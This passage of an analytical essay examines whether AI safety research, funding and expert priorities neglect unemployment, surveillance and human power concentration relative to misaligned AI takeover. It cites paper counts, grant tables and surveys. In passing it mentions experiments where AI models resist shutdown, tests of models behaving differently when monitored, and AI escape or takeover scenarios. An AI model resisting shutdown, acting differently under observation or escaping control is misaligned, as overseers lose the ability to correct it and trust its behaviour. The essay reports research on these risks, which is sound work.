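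Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have a similar problem with the 95% of papers that they classify as "disengagement". They define this as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between safety and ethics, but a paper on a new training method is counted simply because it never mentions them. The other 163 papers are more informative. Of these, 72 cover both sets of concerns but do little to connect them, 59 try to combine them, and only 32 attack the other field. Attacks are relatively more common in ethics papers, and attempts to combine the two in safety papers.

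Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and safety researchers both worry about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance. The main difference is that ethics researchers mostly study injustice and harms that have already occurred, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems could do. But a preference for future problems could lead someone to study mass unemployment or automated dictatorship as easily as extinction.

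### The same conferences, counted twice

By Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers made up 6.4% of what the conferences accepted in 2025, up from 0.5% five years earlier, and they had come to outnumber ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This is some of the best evidence for the critics. Silva and Oduro also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, which may help explain the difference. A researcher can use a set of test questions to learn whether a model refuses to help with a crime, but not whether an employer has used it to replace a translator.

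*Brainrot* (2026) reports rather different results for some of the same conferences. It counts more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the papers it covered, up from about 600, or 9%, in 2022. The most popular topics were "information hazards", which include leaks of private data, and discrimination and hate speech. Silva and Oduro had counted most work on social bias as ethics. The results depend on where each team drew the line between safety and ethics, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini's dispute about the definition of AI safety matters a great deal for any count.

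Neither source limits safety to preventing extinction. The definition Silva and Oduro gave their language models covers misalignment and misuse as well as catastrophic risk. *Brainrot* argues that researchers overlook deskilling and addiction, and in its count the topics that get more attention are mostly privacy and discrimination.

### What companies study

AI companies employ many safety researchers, and their work is widely read. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability, and had a model sort those into eight categories. They credited each institution in proportion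 to its share of a paper's authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

Company researchers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias almost entirely to academics. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The universities published a little over twice as many papers overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). Only 22 papers from either group dealt with behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or romantic attachment to chatbots.

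The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those that only try to make models more capable, so it doesn't mean that 96% of their safety research ignores real-world harm. The categories also make the charge against the safety community hard to test. No category covers employment or concentrated power, and surveillance appears only as one kind of misuse under privacy and security. Alignment includes both stopping a model from seeking power and making it helpful to customers, so the growth of alignment research could reflect fear of takeover, demand for better chatbots, or both.

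Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology for the gaps. They trace how concepts from Bostrom and Yudkowsky spread to companies and then to universities, but they don't measure the ideology's effect. Commercial incentives alone could explain much of the pattern. Alignment training made language models easier to sell, whereas a company that published research on how its product harms users would give evidence to people who might sue it. One way to separate the two explanations would be to compare Anthropic, which has deep roots in the safety community, with Meta or Microsoft, which don't. If the same topics were missing from all three companies' research, ideology would add little to the explanation.

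The universities' 6% is also low, although academics have no chatbot to protect. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies keep the records of how people use these systems, and outsiders can't see them. An academic who wanted to study misinformation from a commercial chatbot might have to test the model in a laboratory instead.

Companies' published safety policies are more clearly lopsided. According to Silva and Oduro, they converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no level of discrimination at which a company would have to act, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do. These policies put catastrophes first, but most of the catastrophes involve a person misusing AI, and only loss of control corresponds to misaligned takeover.

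### Lists of risks

Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT took a broader approach in *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collected 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks, according to a summary in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI. The repository sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. One category is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Others cover the centralisation of power, inequality and worse jobs, and the devaluation of human effort. Surveillance shares a category with disinformation. Extinction has no category of its own, presumably because several of these risks could lead to it.

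About three-quarters of the frameworks covered the failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, and nearly as many covered socioeconomic and environmental harms. Both domains are very broad, so the similar shares may not reflect balanced attention to particular dangers. The first includes ordinary unreliability as well as AI takeover, and the second includes pollution as well as monopoly. The frameworks also come from governments and international organisations as well as researchers, so they don't represent the safety community. And because frameworks are meant to be complete, their compilers tend to mention a danger even if they don't plan to address it.

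Later researchers have used the repository as a common reference. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares how often each risk appears in reports by American state committees with how often it appears in the repository's sources. It warns that the comparison is uneven, because only the repository's sources were written to categorise risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the same categories to consult 272 experts. One of them imagined the three largest AI companies gaining power from the data they hold and selling that data to a government for surveillance, a scenario that a count by topic would have to split between two categories.

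### How a topic becomes standard

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They examined online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, safety research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a method in which researchers observe a group's behavior. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Shazeda Ahmed said the team began by looking at who had received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

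The people they found had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy. Besides *Superintelligence*, many had read *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. They published on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts.

The four sites suggest how a topic could become standard. A student reads about misaligned AI in a book, and a careers adviser recommends jobs that deal with it. Forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive, which makes the work seem urgent. A sponsor then offers a prize for progress on a particular question, and the entries become reading for the next students. Unemployment could be overlooked without anyone deciding that it is unimportant, if no reading list, job advert or prize mentions it.

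The people in the chain don't all have to be techno-optimists. Ahmed told Justin Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that some computer science professors took grants to get a term off teaching and didn't look into the beliefs behind the money. She had also met people in EA-branded clothing who disagreed with some of the movement's ideas but liked its members. If the founders' enthusiasm influenced the first agenda, habit and funding could have kept that agenda in place among people who never shared the enthusiasm. A survey of today's researchers might then find no link between their optimism and their topics, which would complicate premise 3.

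A qualitative study can't measure how many people changed topic because of a grant or a prize. Ahmed and her colleagues also set out to describe one community without comparing it with others. AI ethics has its own favourite books, funders and conferences, which may channel newcomers just as effectively. Ahmed isn't neutral about the subject. She told Hendrix that listening to people with speculative fears takes policymakers' time away from solvable problems. The mechanisms she describes are plausible whatever one thinks of those fears, but they would draw people just as effectively to a topic that deserved the attention.

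The publication Transformer reports that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers, recently attracted a rush of newcomers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, explained why university researchers joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." This looks like herding, though towards a method rather than a particular danger.

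Criticism can also change the field's standard topics. *Studying People to Study AI* describes how the safety field expanded into technical AI governance and the safety of whole systems, including the people and organisations around a model, after scholars criticised it for neglecting AI's complex effects on society.

### What the counts miss

Most of the counts draw on computer science, but the leading research on work and surveillance is published in other fields. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for his research on automation and wages, was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He publishes mainly in economics journals, which none of the conference counts include. Lawyers who study face recognition write for law reviews. A safety researcher who wants to know how AI will affect wages might reasonably read Acemoglu's work and keep testing models instead of researching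 wages.

Researchers' training also limits which topics they can study. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning can test whether a model behaves differently when its input indicates that people are monitoring it. The same person would need several years of economics to estimate how a new model affects office workers' pay. We should therefore expect few papers about unemployment from machine learning researchers, even if they are very worried about it.

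The conference counts also leave out safety research that appears only on forums. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. The counts are therefore likely to miss some of the people most worried about takeover and to understate the field's concern about it.

Companies also filter what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If a company has published no paper on job losses, it may be that nobody there cared about the subject, or that someone did but expected the lawyers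 to reject the paper.

Even a perfect count of topics wouldn't show why researchers chose them. Two researchers might test together whether a model can break into a computer network without help, one afraid that the model will copy itself and escape, and the other that a government will use it against dissidents. Their joint paper would be a single entry in the database.

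## Where the money goes

Grants show priorities in a way that papers can't, because a donor can't give the same dollar to two organisations. The largest AI safety funders mostly aim to prevent catastrophes, and together they give many times more than a prominent coalition of foundations concerned with jobs, education and democracy. That partly supports premise 2. But few of the funders publish how much of their money goes to work on AI takeover and how much to work on pandemics, cyberattacks or dictatorship.

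### The main safety funders

Manifund, a platform that passes donations on to safety projects, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It compiled the figures largely from public information and sometimes had to guess.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Catastrophic risks from AI, including misuse and loss of control |
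| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Defence against biological and cyber threats, safety of AI models, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Advice to major donors, and a fund for frontier AI |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Misuse of AI, welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe, international cooperation |
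| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | A shared platform on which donors choose what to support |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Urgent gaps in safety work |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Academic research on trustworthy AI |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | New people and projects in AI safety and biosecurity |
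| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Individuals and young organisations working on a range of AI risks |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Public proposals that donors pick for themselves |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Early-stage safety and governance projects |

The list adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These sums count some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving makes a grant to BlueDot, which then makes grants of its own. Some of the 2026 figures are also little more than hopes. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target, and as of November the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of the grants behind its figure.

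Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Manifund reached its figure of $409 million for Coefficient by adding up the grants in two of its funds. One of these covers global catastrophic risks in general, so the figure may include some grants that have little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives slightly different figures of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. These cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and supporting new organisations, but not biosecurity, which had received more than $150 million by September 2026.

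The funders' stated purposes fit the catastrophic half of premise 2 better than the half about extinction and takeover. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* describes the dangers as "misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems". "Misuse" could mean a terrorist designing a virus or a general planning a coup, and a donor can support work on both without deciding which is worse. Manifund's summaries explicitly mention power concentration only for the GTR fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers finances. The fund has €50 million to spend over three to seven years, but that money also covers loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, international agreements and the gradual effects of AI on people.

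Funders treat jobs and wages mostly as a side topic. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects. Coefficient is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and will use part of the money to study the economics of AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another Coefficient programme, worth $10–30 million, on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. That programme's budget is large for a new topic but equals only 1–3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

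### Ten foundations and $500 million

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, an initiative that will spend $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) lists the initiative's priorities as labour and the economy, the humanities, security, democracy and education. Readers familiar with the safety literature may misread these terms. Under security, for example, the MacArthur Foundation mentions driverless cars and automated decisions about credit.

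The pledge averages $100 million a year. Coefficient alone gave about four times that in 2025 and expects to give ten times that in 2026, while the 13 safety funders together expect to give more than 18 times that. Macroscopic, a Swiss organisation little known outside the field, plans to give up to $100 million this year, although some of that will go to animal welfare and other causes.

These ratios are rough, partly because Coefficient counts a grant in the year it commits the money. For example, it is giving Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, more than $70 million to spend over two years. If Coefficient's grants lasted two years on average, its billion would pay for about $500 million of work a year, still five times Humanity AI's average. The foundations' pooled fund was not due to make its first grants until 2026, and in September Humanity AI (2026) invited community groups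 to apply for a total of $10 million.

The two sets of funders also overlap. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, but it contributed to a safety research fund set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The OpenAI Foundation belongs on Manifund's list, but its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces a further $50 million for 163 local charities, arts groups and news organisations. That money would fit well within Humanity AI's priorities.

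A larger gap in the comparison is work that nobody labels as AI. Ford and MacArthur supported workers' groups and civil liberties long before ChatGPT. A union with a general grant might spend some of it on bargaining over software that schedules shifts, and a privacy charity might sue over face recognition, but a count of AI funding could miss both grants. Humanity AI also includes grants that each foundation makes from its own budget, some of which it might have made anyway. Other donors belong to neither group. The Human Rights Foundation, for instance, is paying an organisation to track China's use of AI for surveillance.

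The comparison also leaves out governments and companies. Labour ministries, competition authorities and privacy regulators spend public money on three of the problems that critics care about, and AI companies pay their own safety teams. Manifund also omits Nvidia's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Public spending on employment and privacy is almost certainly much larger than the philanthropy on both sides, even if little of it deals with AI yet. The comparison therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that, among donors who give specifically because of AI, those who worry about catastrophe have much more money.

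### What the Freedom Track paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes enough detail to show how one of these budgets is divided. The fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 for Moskovitz too. It has a main panel of evaluators and separate panels for fairness and freedom. Its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) calls a society free when people can pursue their goals "without fear of arbitrary interference from those holding the reins of power". The fund asked Freedom Track applicants how to avoid concentrated authority in governments and corporations. It planned to give $2–4 million through each of the two tracks.

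In the 2026 round, the fund recommended $63.13 million. The Freedom Track accounted for $31.22 million of that, nearly eight times the top of the estimate. The Main Track recommended $13.49 million and the Fairness Track $8.02 million. The rest came from a calculation that averages the evaluators' views.

Each track is a panel of evaluators that can recommend any eligible application, so the Freedom Track's half of the round did not necessarily go towards preventing tyranny. If it all had, premise 2 would look much weaker. In the previous year's round, the Freedom panel recommended $13.99 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Applications submitted for consideration under freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all the panels combined. Another $10.71 million went to applications marked for both freedom and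 fairness, and $18.91 million to those marked for neither.

Ten recommendations account for half of the Freedom panel's money in 2025. The largest, at $1.56 million, was for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The main panel recommended $46,000 for the institute. About $1 million of the Freedom panel's money was for a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into alignment. Palisade Research, which has run experiments where AI models resist shutdown, was also among the ten. Several of the others work on AI policy. A law that forces companies to disclose what their models can do might restrain a power-seeking executive as well as an AI that escapes human control.

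The Prague research group ACS, which was to receive $689,000 from the panel, has a clearer connection to people's loss of power. Its members helped write the paper that made "gradual disempowerment" a common term in the field. But the panel recommended only $6,000 for Forethought Research, which published one of the main studies of AI-enabled coups, and all the panels together recommended $103,000 for Forethought. It may have needed little from this fund, since a panel considers what each further dollar would achieve as well as whether the topic matters.

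So the panel spent heavily on stopping AI from escaping human control. That counts as spending against concentrated power only if AI takeover is a form of concentrated power. The fund changes its evaluators from round to round, so the 2026 panel may have chosen differently, but only a check of each grant would show whether its $31.22 million was spending against human tyranny.

Two of the Fairness panel's three members in 2025 were Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. The panel recommended $1.8 million in grants, about 5% of the round. Some of this was for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University and for the AI & Democracy Foundation, but the largest recommendation, $318,000, was for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy institute that grew out of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Either evaluators with a strong interest in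 ethics still found many safety organisations worth funding, or they had few ethics projects to choose from. The fund probably gets few applications from people who study problems such as biased hiring software, because it has "survival" in its name and its website cites the threat of extinction.

### How far donors steer the grants

Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and Tallinn enters how much he values following each evaluator's judgement. Software then uses these entries to divide the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The Freedom panel exceeded its budget in 2025 because Tallinn gave its members so much weight. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the 2026 evaluators, describes evaluators competing to convince the funders. The donors' convictions therefore affect the grants both when the fund picks the evaluators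 and when the donors decide whom to trust.

Some of those convictions are openly transhumanist. In 2026 the fund set aside $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement", arguing that making people more intelligent could help them keep pace with AI and avoid being replaced by it. In 2025 it recommended $667,000 for the fertility company Ovelle Bio and $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which opposes ageing. These sums are a small part of the budget, and the fund offered as much for climate change and animal welfare as for enhancement. Tallinn's stated priorities for AI include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, along with tools that use AI to improve people's intelligence and health. He is a good example of a techno-optimist whose optimism depends on AI being made safe, and most of his money goes towards that safety work.

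Coefficient is a harder case for the critics. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, spent most of his career there on global health and American policy. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls doubting that AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues thought, and says that years of rapid progress in AI changed his expectations. He seems to have changed his forecast, although he also welcomes a new fund for economic growth, which someone who disliked technology would be unlikely to run. Coefficient gave away more than $1 billion in 2025, so well over half went to causes other than AI safety. These include malaria and farm animal welfare, and a love of technology doesn't explain an interest in the latter.

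Even so, a handful of people at Coefficient have great influence over what the field studies. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, predicts that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, nearly a third of Humanity AI's annual average. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* points out that many recipients would have no other funder if Coefficient left. In its current call for new safety organisations, Coefficient automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A researcher interested in both AI's effect on wages and rogue AI therefore has a reason to propose work on rogue AI, whether or not they share the funder's philosophy.

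The donors' fortunes may matter as much as their beliefs. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund's founder suspects that the wealth of both Tallinn and Moskovitz depends heavily on AI. More such money may be coming. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to the stock-market listings of two AI companies, and Anthropic has since gone public. Someone who owns a lot of Anthropic stock could sincerely want to prevent extinction and still be less keen on breaking up AI companies. Coefficient has tried to limit this conflict of interest by giving its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, but it can't remove the conflict for new donors who earned their money at those companies.

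### The reply from neglectedness

Funders accused of skewed priorities can answer that they choose neglected problems. Coefficient says it seeks "the most important and neglected problems" in its AI and biosecurity work, and Berger wants it to keep betting on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. When Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, very few philanthropists took the subject seriously, while unions, ministries, university departments and campaigning lawyers already worked on labour and privacy. Putting a whole budget into AI safety could then have been as reasonable as giving it all to malaria charities.

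The reply is weaker in 2026, because the same donors have made AI safety much less neglected. By its own count, Coefficient has increased its annual commitments about sixfold in two years. If the best projects get funded first, each further dollar should do less good than the last, and other problems should start to look more attractive. Coefficient answers that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, that good proposals are multiplying, and that organisations need money early because they take time to grow. These are respectable reasons for spending more, but they concern urgency and opportunity, and they have to be weighed against the fall in neglectedness.

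Governments may also be unprepared for mass unemployment, even if they have labour ministries. Officials know how to retrain people after a factory closes, but if most office workers lost their jobs within a few years, governments would need different taxes and benefits, and perhaps a different way of distributing income. A funder who sets unemployment aside because governments already handle it should first check how much of the existing work deals with job losses that extreme.

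The funders' reply fits power concentration worst. Competition authorities and activists work on ordinary monopoly, and democracy is one of Humanity AI's five priorities, but AI-enabled human takeover gets far less support. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the EA movement, has guessed that the EA and AI safety communities give AI safety 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as they give this danger, after allowing for quality. He made the guess in an online comment, and he may be inclined to think that such takeovers get too little because he works at Forethought, which studies them. Applied to Manifund's total for 2026, his ratio would imply between $18 million and $185 million for work on this danger. The top of that range would fund a substantial field, but the bottom would be less than half of what Coefficient is giving Redwood alone.

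A low budget doesn't prove a mistake, because EA organisations consider importance and tractability as well as neglectedness. Funders might think that a human takeover is less likely than an AI takeover, that money can do less about it, or that some of their existing grants already help. Secure AI models are harder for a would-be dictator to steal, and Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can influence AI. But these replies depend on judgements about importance and tractability, and anyone who puts weight on neglectedness should see even a tenfold gap as a reason to look harder for projects. Some leaders of the field seem to agree, since power concentration came first in a small poll that MacAskill ran at a safety summit in February 2026.

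Coefficient helps to create organisations when it thinks one is missing. It recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. A shortage of organisations working on human takeover is therefore a weaker reason for Coefficient to limit its funding in that area than it would be for a funder that waits for applications.

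## What safety researchers and other experts say worries them

Grants and papers show what the AI safety community already works on. Many of its leading members say extra effort should go to AI-enabled human takeover, while those who want less work on misaligned AI takeover slightly outnumber those who want more. These views count against the part of premise 2 that concerns AI takeover. Unemployment and surveillance are harder to assess because surveys of safety researchers seldom cover them.

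### The February 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees how likely they thought a catastrophe was, when they expected AGI, and where the community should put its resources. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

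The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

This figure combines the chances of human extinction and disempowerment, and the question named no cause, so it isn't the chance that AI will kill everyone. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and another expected most of the danger to come from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Humans can be disempowered without going extinct. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports a scenario from the researcher Daniel Filan in which AI systems run the world's economy and humans live on in a kind of wildlife preserve the size of Australia. It's less clear whether a permanent human dictatorship would count as disempowerment, since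 almost everyone would have lost power but a human would still hold it.

The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks. They scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more to go to AI-enabled human takeover (the organisers' example was a permanent authoritarian state), and the mean was +0.78. "Better futures" (making a surviving civilisation go well, not only ensuring that it survives) scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14, so the average answer slightly favoured fewer resources.

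The overall preference for less work on misaligned takeover came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI later. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033. Respondents whose date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those with a later date leaned substantially towards less. People who expect AGI soon may think there is hardly time to learn how to control it, and those who expect it later may trust the researchers already working on the problem to make progress.

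This split is some evidence against premise 3, because it suggests that people's priorities depend on their forecasts. But the organisers didn't ask how attendees felt about technology, so enthusiasm for it could still affect priorities among people who share a forecast.

Attendees could also pick up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, even though technical work dominates the field's publications.

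### Wanting more of something is different from ranking it first

The summit attendees said only that human takeover deserves more effort than it gets. The result would be a stronger reply to the critics if they had called human takeover the greater danger.

Suppose the community spends $100 million a year on AI takeover and $2 million on human takeover, a ratio within the range MacAskill guessed. A donor who thinks AI takeover deserves five times as much as human takeover would divide the same $102 million into $85 million and $17 million. In the summit survey, she would answer "less" for AI takeover and "much more" for human takeover, although she considers AI takeover by far the more important problem.

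Some attendees reasoned this way. One wrote that all the risks were extremely important and that the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies.

The question also didn't make clear whether the total budget was fixed or growing. With a fixed budget, more money for one risk means less for another, but with a growing one, a respondent can answer "more" for every risk. One critic of the survey guessed that some attendees had assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. If so, the −0.14 for misaligned takeover is an average of answers to two different questions, and its small difference from zero means little.

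MacAskill put a different question to 16 of the attendees. He asked them to rank nine areas by imagining that they were assigning one highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. He combined the rankings with a Borda count, which awards points for each place and adds them up. The resulting order was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after AGI
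5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't communicate with each other)
9. The governance of space

This is closer to a ranking, but it still concerns one additional person. A hospital with twenty surgeons and no anaesthetist should hire an anaesthetist next, even if its managers think surgery is more important. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that the respondents were probably not typical. His list included acausal trade and space governance but not unemployment or surveillance, so the 16 attendees couldn't rank those two.

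The attendees also wrote memos for one another, and the organisers' summary of them reports broad agreement that power concentration, lock-in and authoritarian rule "could be equally important to alignment". This judgement concerns importance as well as neglect, although "could be" makes it a weak claim. People at the centre of the field have therefore noticed the danger of human tyranny, and many think it gets too little attention, though they may still put it second to alignment.

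### The guest list and the reading list

One critic of the survey thought the result was partly circular. The critic said the organisers invited people who mostly shared the outlook of the EA movement and of two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. They highlighted memos in which high-status members of that circle argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, then polled the attendees and presented the answers as the view of leaders in AI safety. The critic guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

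An organiser accepted some of this. There was selection, which the organiser considered fair because the event was about existential risk. The agenda included talks on human takeover, some of the most popular memos emphasised it, and some people took the survey after reading them. But the organisers highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos arguing for more attention to the dangers of aligned AI, which does what its owners want, received many votes. The organiser also thought that many attendees had probably answered the survey before seeing the memos or the full agenda, but did not have complete data.

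The reply makes it less likely that the reading list produced the result, since the votes for those memos suggest that many attendees already agreed with them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the guest list. Another commenter named five groups that might think differently: Yudkowsky's research institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic's staff. An attendee replied that about half of these were decently represented.

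A broader guest list could have shifted the result in either direction. More people from Yudkowsky's institute would probably have added votes for work on misaligned AI, and more people who study politics might have added some for work on human takeover. AI ethics researchers, who rarely attend summits on existential risk, would presumably have asked why discrimination and surveillance got so little attention.

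The objection is also a problem for critics of AI safety. If influential insiders were promoting work on human takeover, the centre of the community was not fixated on rogue machines. A critic could respond that leaders' opinions follow fashion and may change again.

Some safety researchers held such views well before the 2026 memos. McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The most common story was takeover by misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two rejected. One of those two, Alex Turner, thought that an AI would take over only if a human told it to.

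Nora Belrose gave AI takeover about a 1% chance and a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power about 5%. She reasoned that people's ability to work now limits how poor they can become, and that AI might remove that limit. Gillian Hadfield worried that untrustworthy AI in banks and courts would destroy people's trust in institutions, as a bank run does. These answers concern likelihood and severity rather than extra resources, so they avoid the ambiguity of the summit survey.

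But McLean picked interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, and all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available. Topics also varied between interviews, so the eight people who neither accepted nor rejected the takeover story may not have discussed it. The interviews show that safety researchers disagreed about the main danger, but not how many were on each side.

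### What the EA movement prioritises

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 1,850 members of the effective altruism movement rated causes on a scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". AI risks tied for first place with global health and poverty, which had led clearly in 2015. About 35% called AI risks a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health. More engaged members rated AI risks higher and global health lower.

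Respondents also said how they would divide all of the movement's resources between broad groups of causes, which avoids the problem with "more" and "less". On average, they gave about 35% to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), 37% to causes that help people in the near term, and 24% to animals.

These figures are weak evidence for or against premise 2. Most members of the movement don't do AI safety research, and "AI risks" was a single item in the survey. Someone who feared a president commanding a robot army would have given the same answer as someone who feared a superintelligence with its own plans.

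The survey is more useful for premise 3, because it also included questions about philosophical ideas. One was that most of the value we can expect in the future will come from the experiences of digital minds, which is close to the transhumanist vision. Others were that effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good, that one should be roughly neutral about risk, and that it is fine to support projects with a small chance of a huge benefit. People who agreed with these ideas tended to give higher priority to AI risks and lower priority to global health and climate change. Agreement with the ideas correlated more strongly with concern about AI than with concern about other existential risks.

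A critic could fairly cite this as a moderate correlation between grand visions of the future and worry about AI. The causation could run in either direction, since people who start to worry about AI soon meet arguments about digital minds. On average, respondents were mildly sceptical about digital minds and divided about the long-term future. Because "AI risks" was a single item, the responses don't show whether people with the grandest visions worry more about extinction than about dictatorship.

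### A panel drawn from both communities

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides a better comparison of dangers. Alexander Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the spread of the others' answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

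Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on the governance and risks of AI, so the panel was not a sample of the AI safety community. When they listed the subjects they knew, 125 named AI that pursues its own goals and 100 named unfair discrimination. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine at leading AI companies.

In one question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three that worried them most over the next five years. The most popular choices were:

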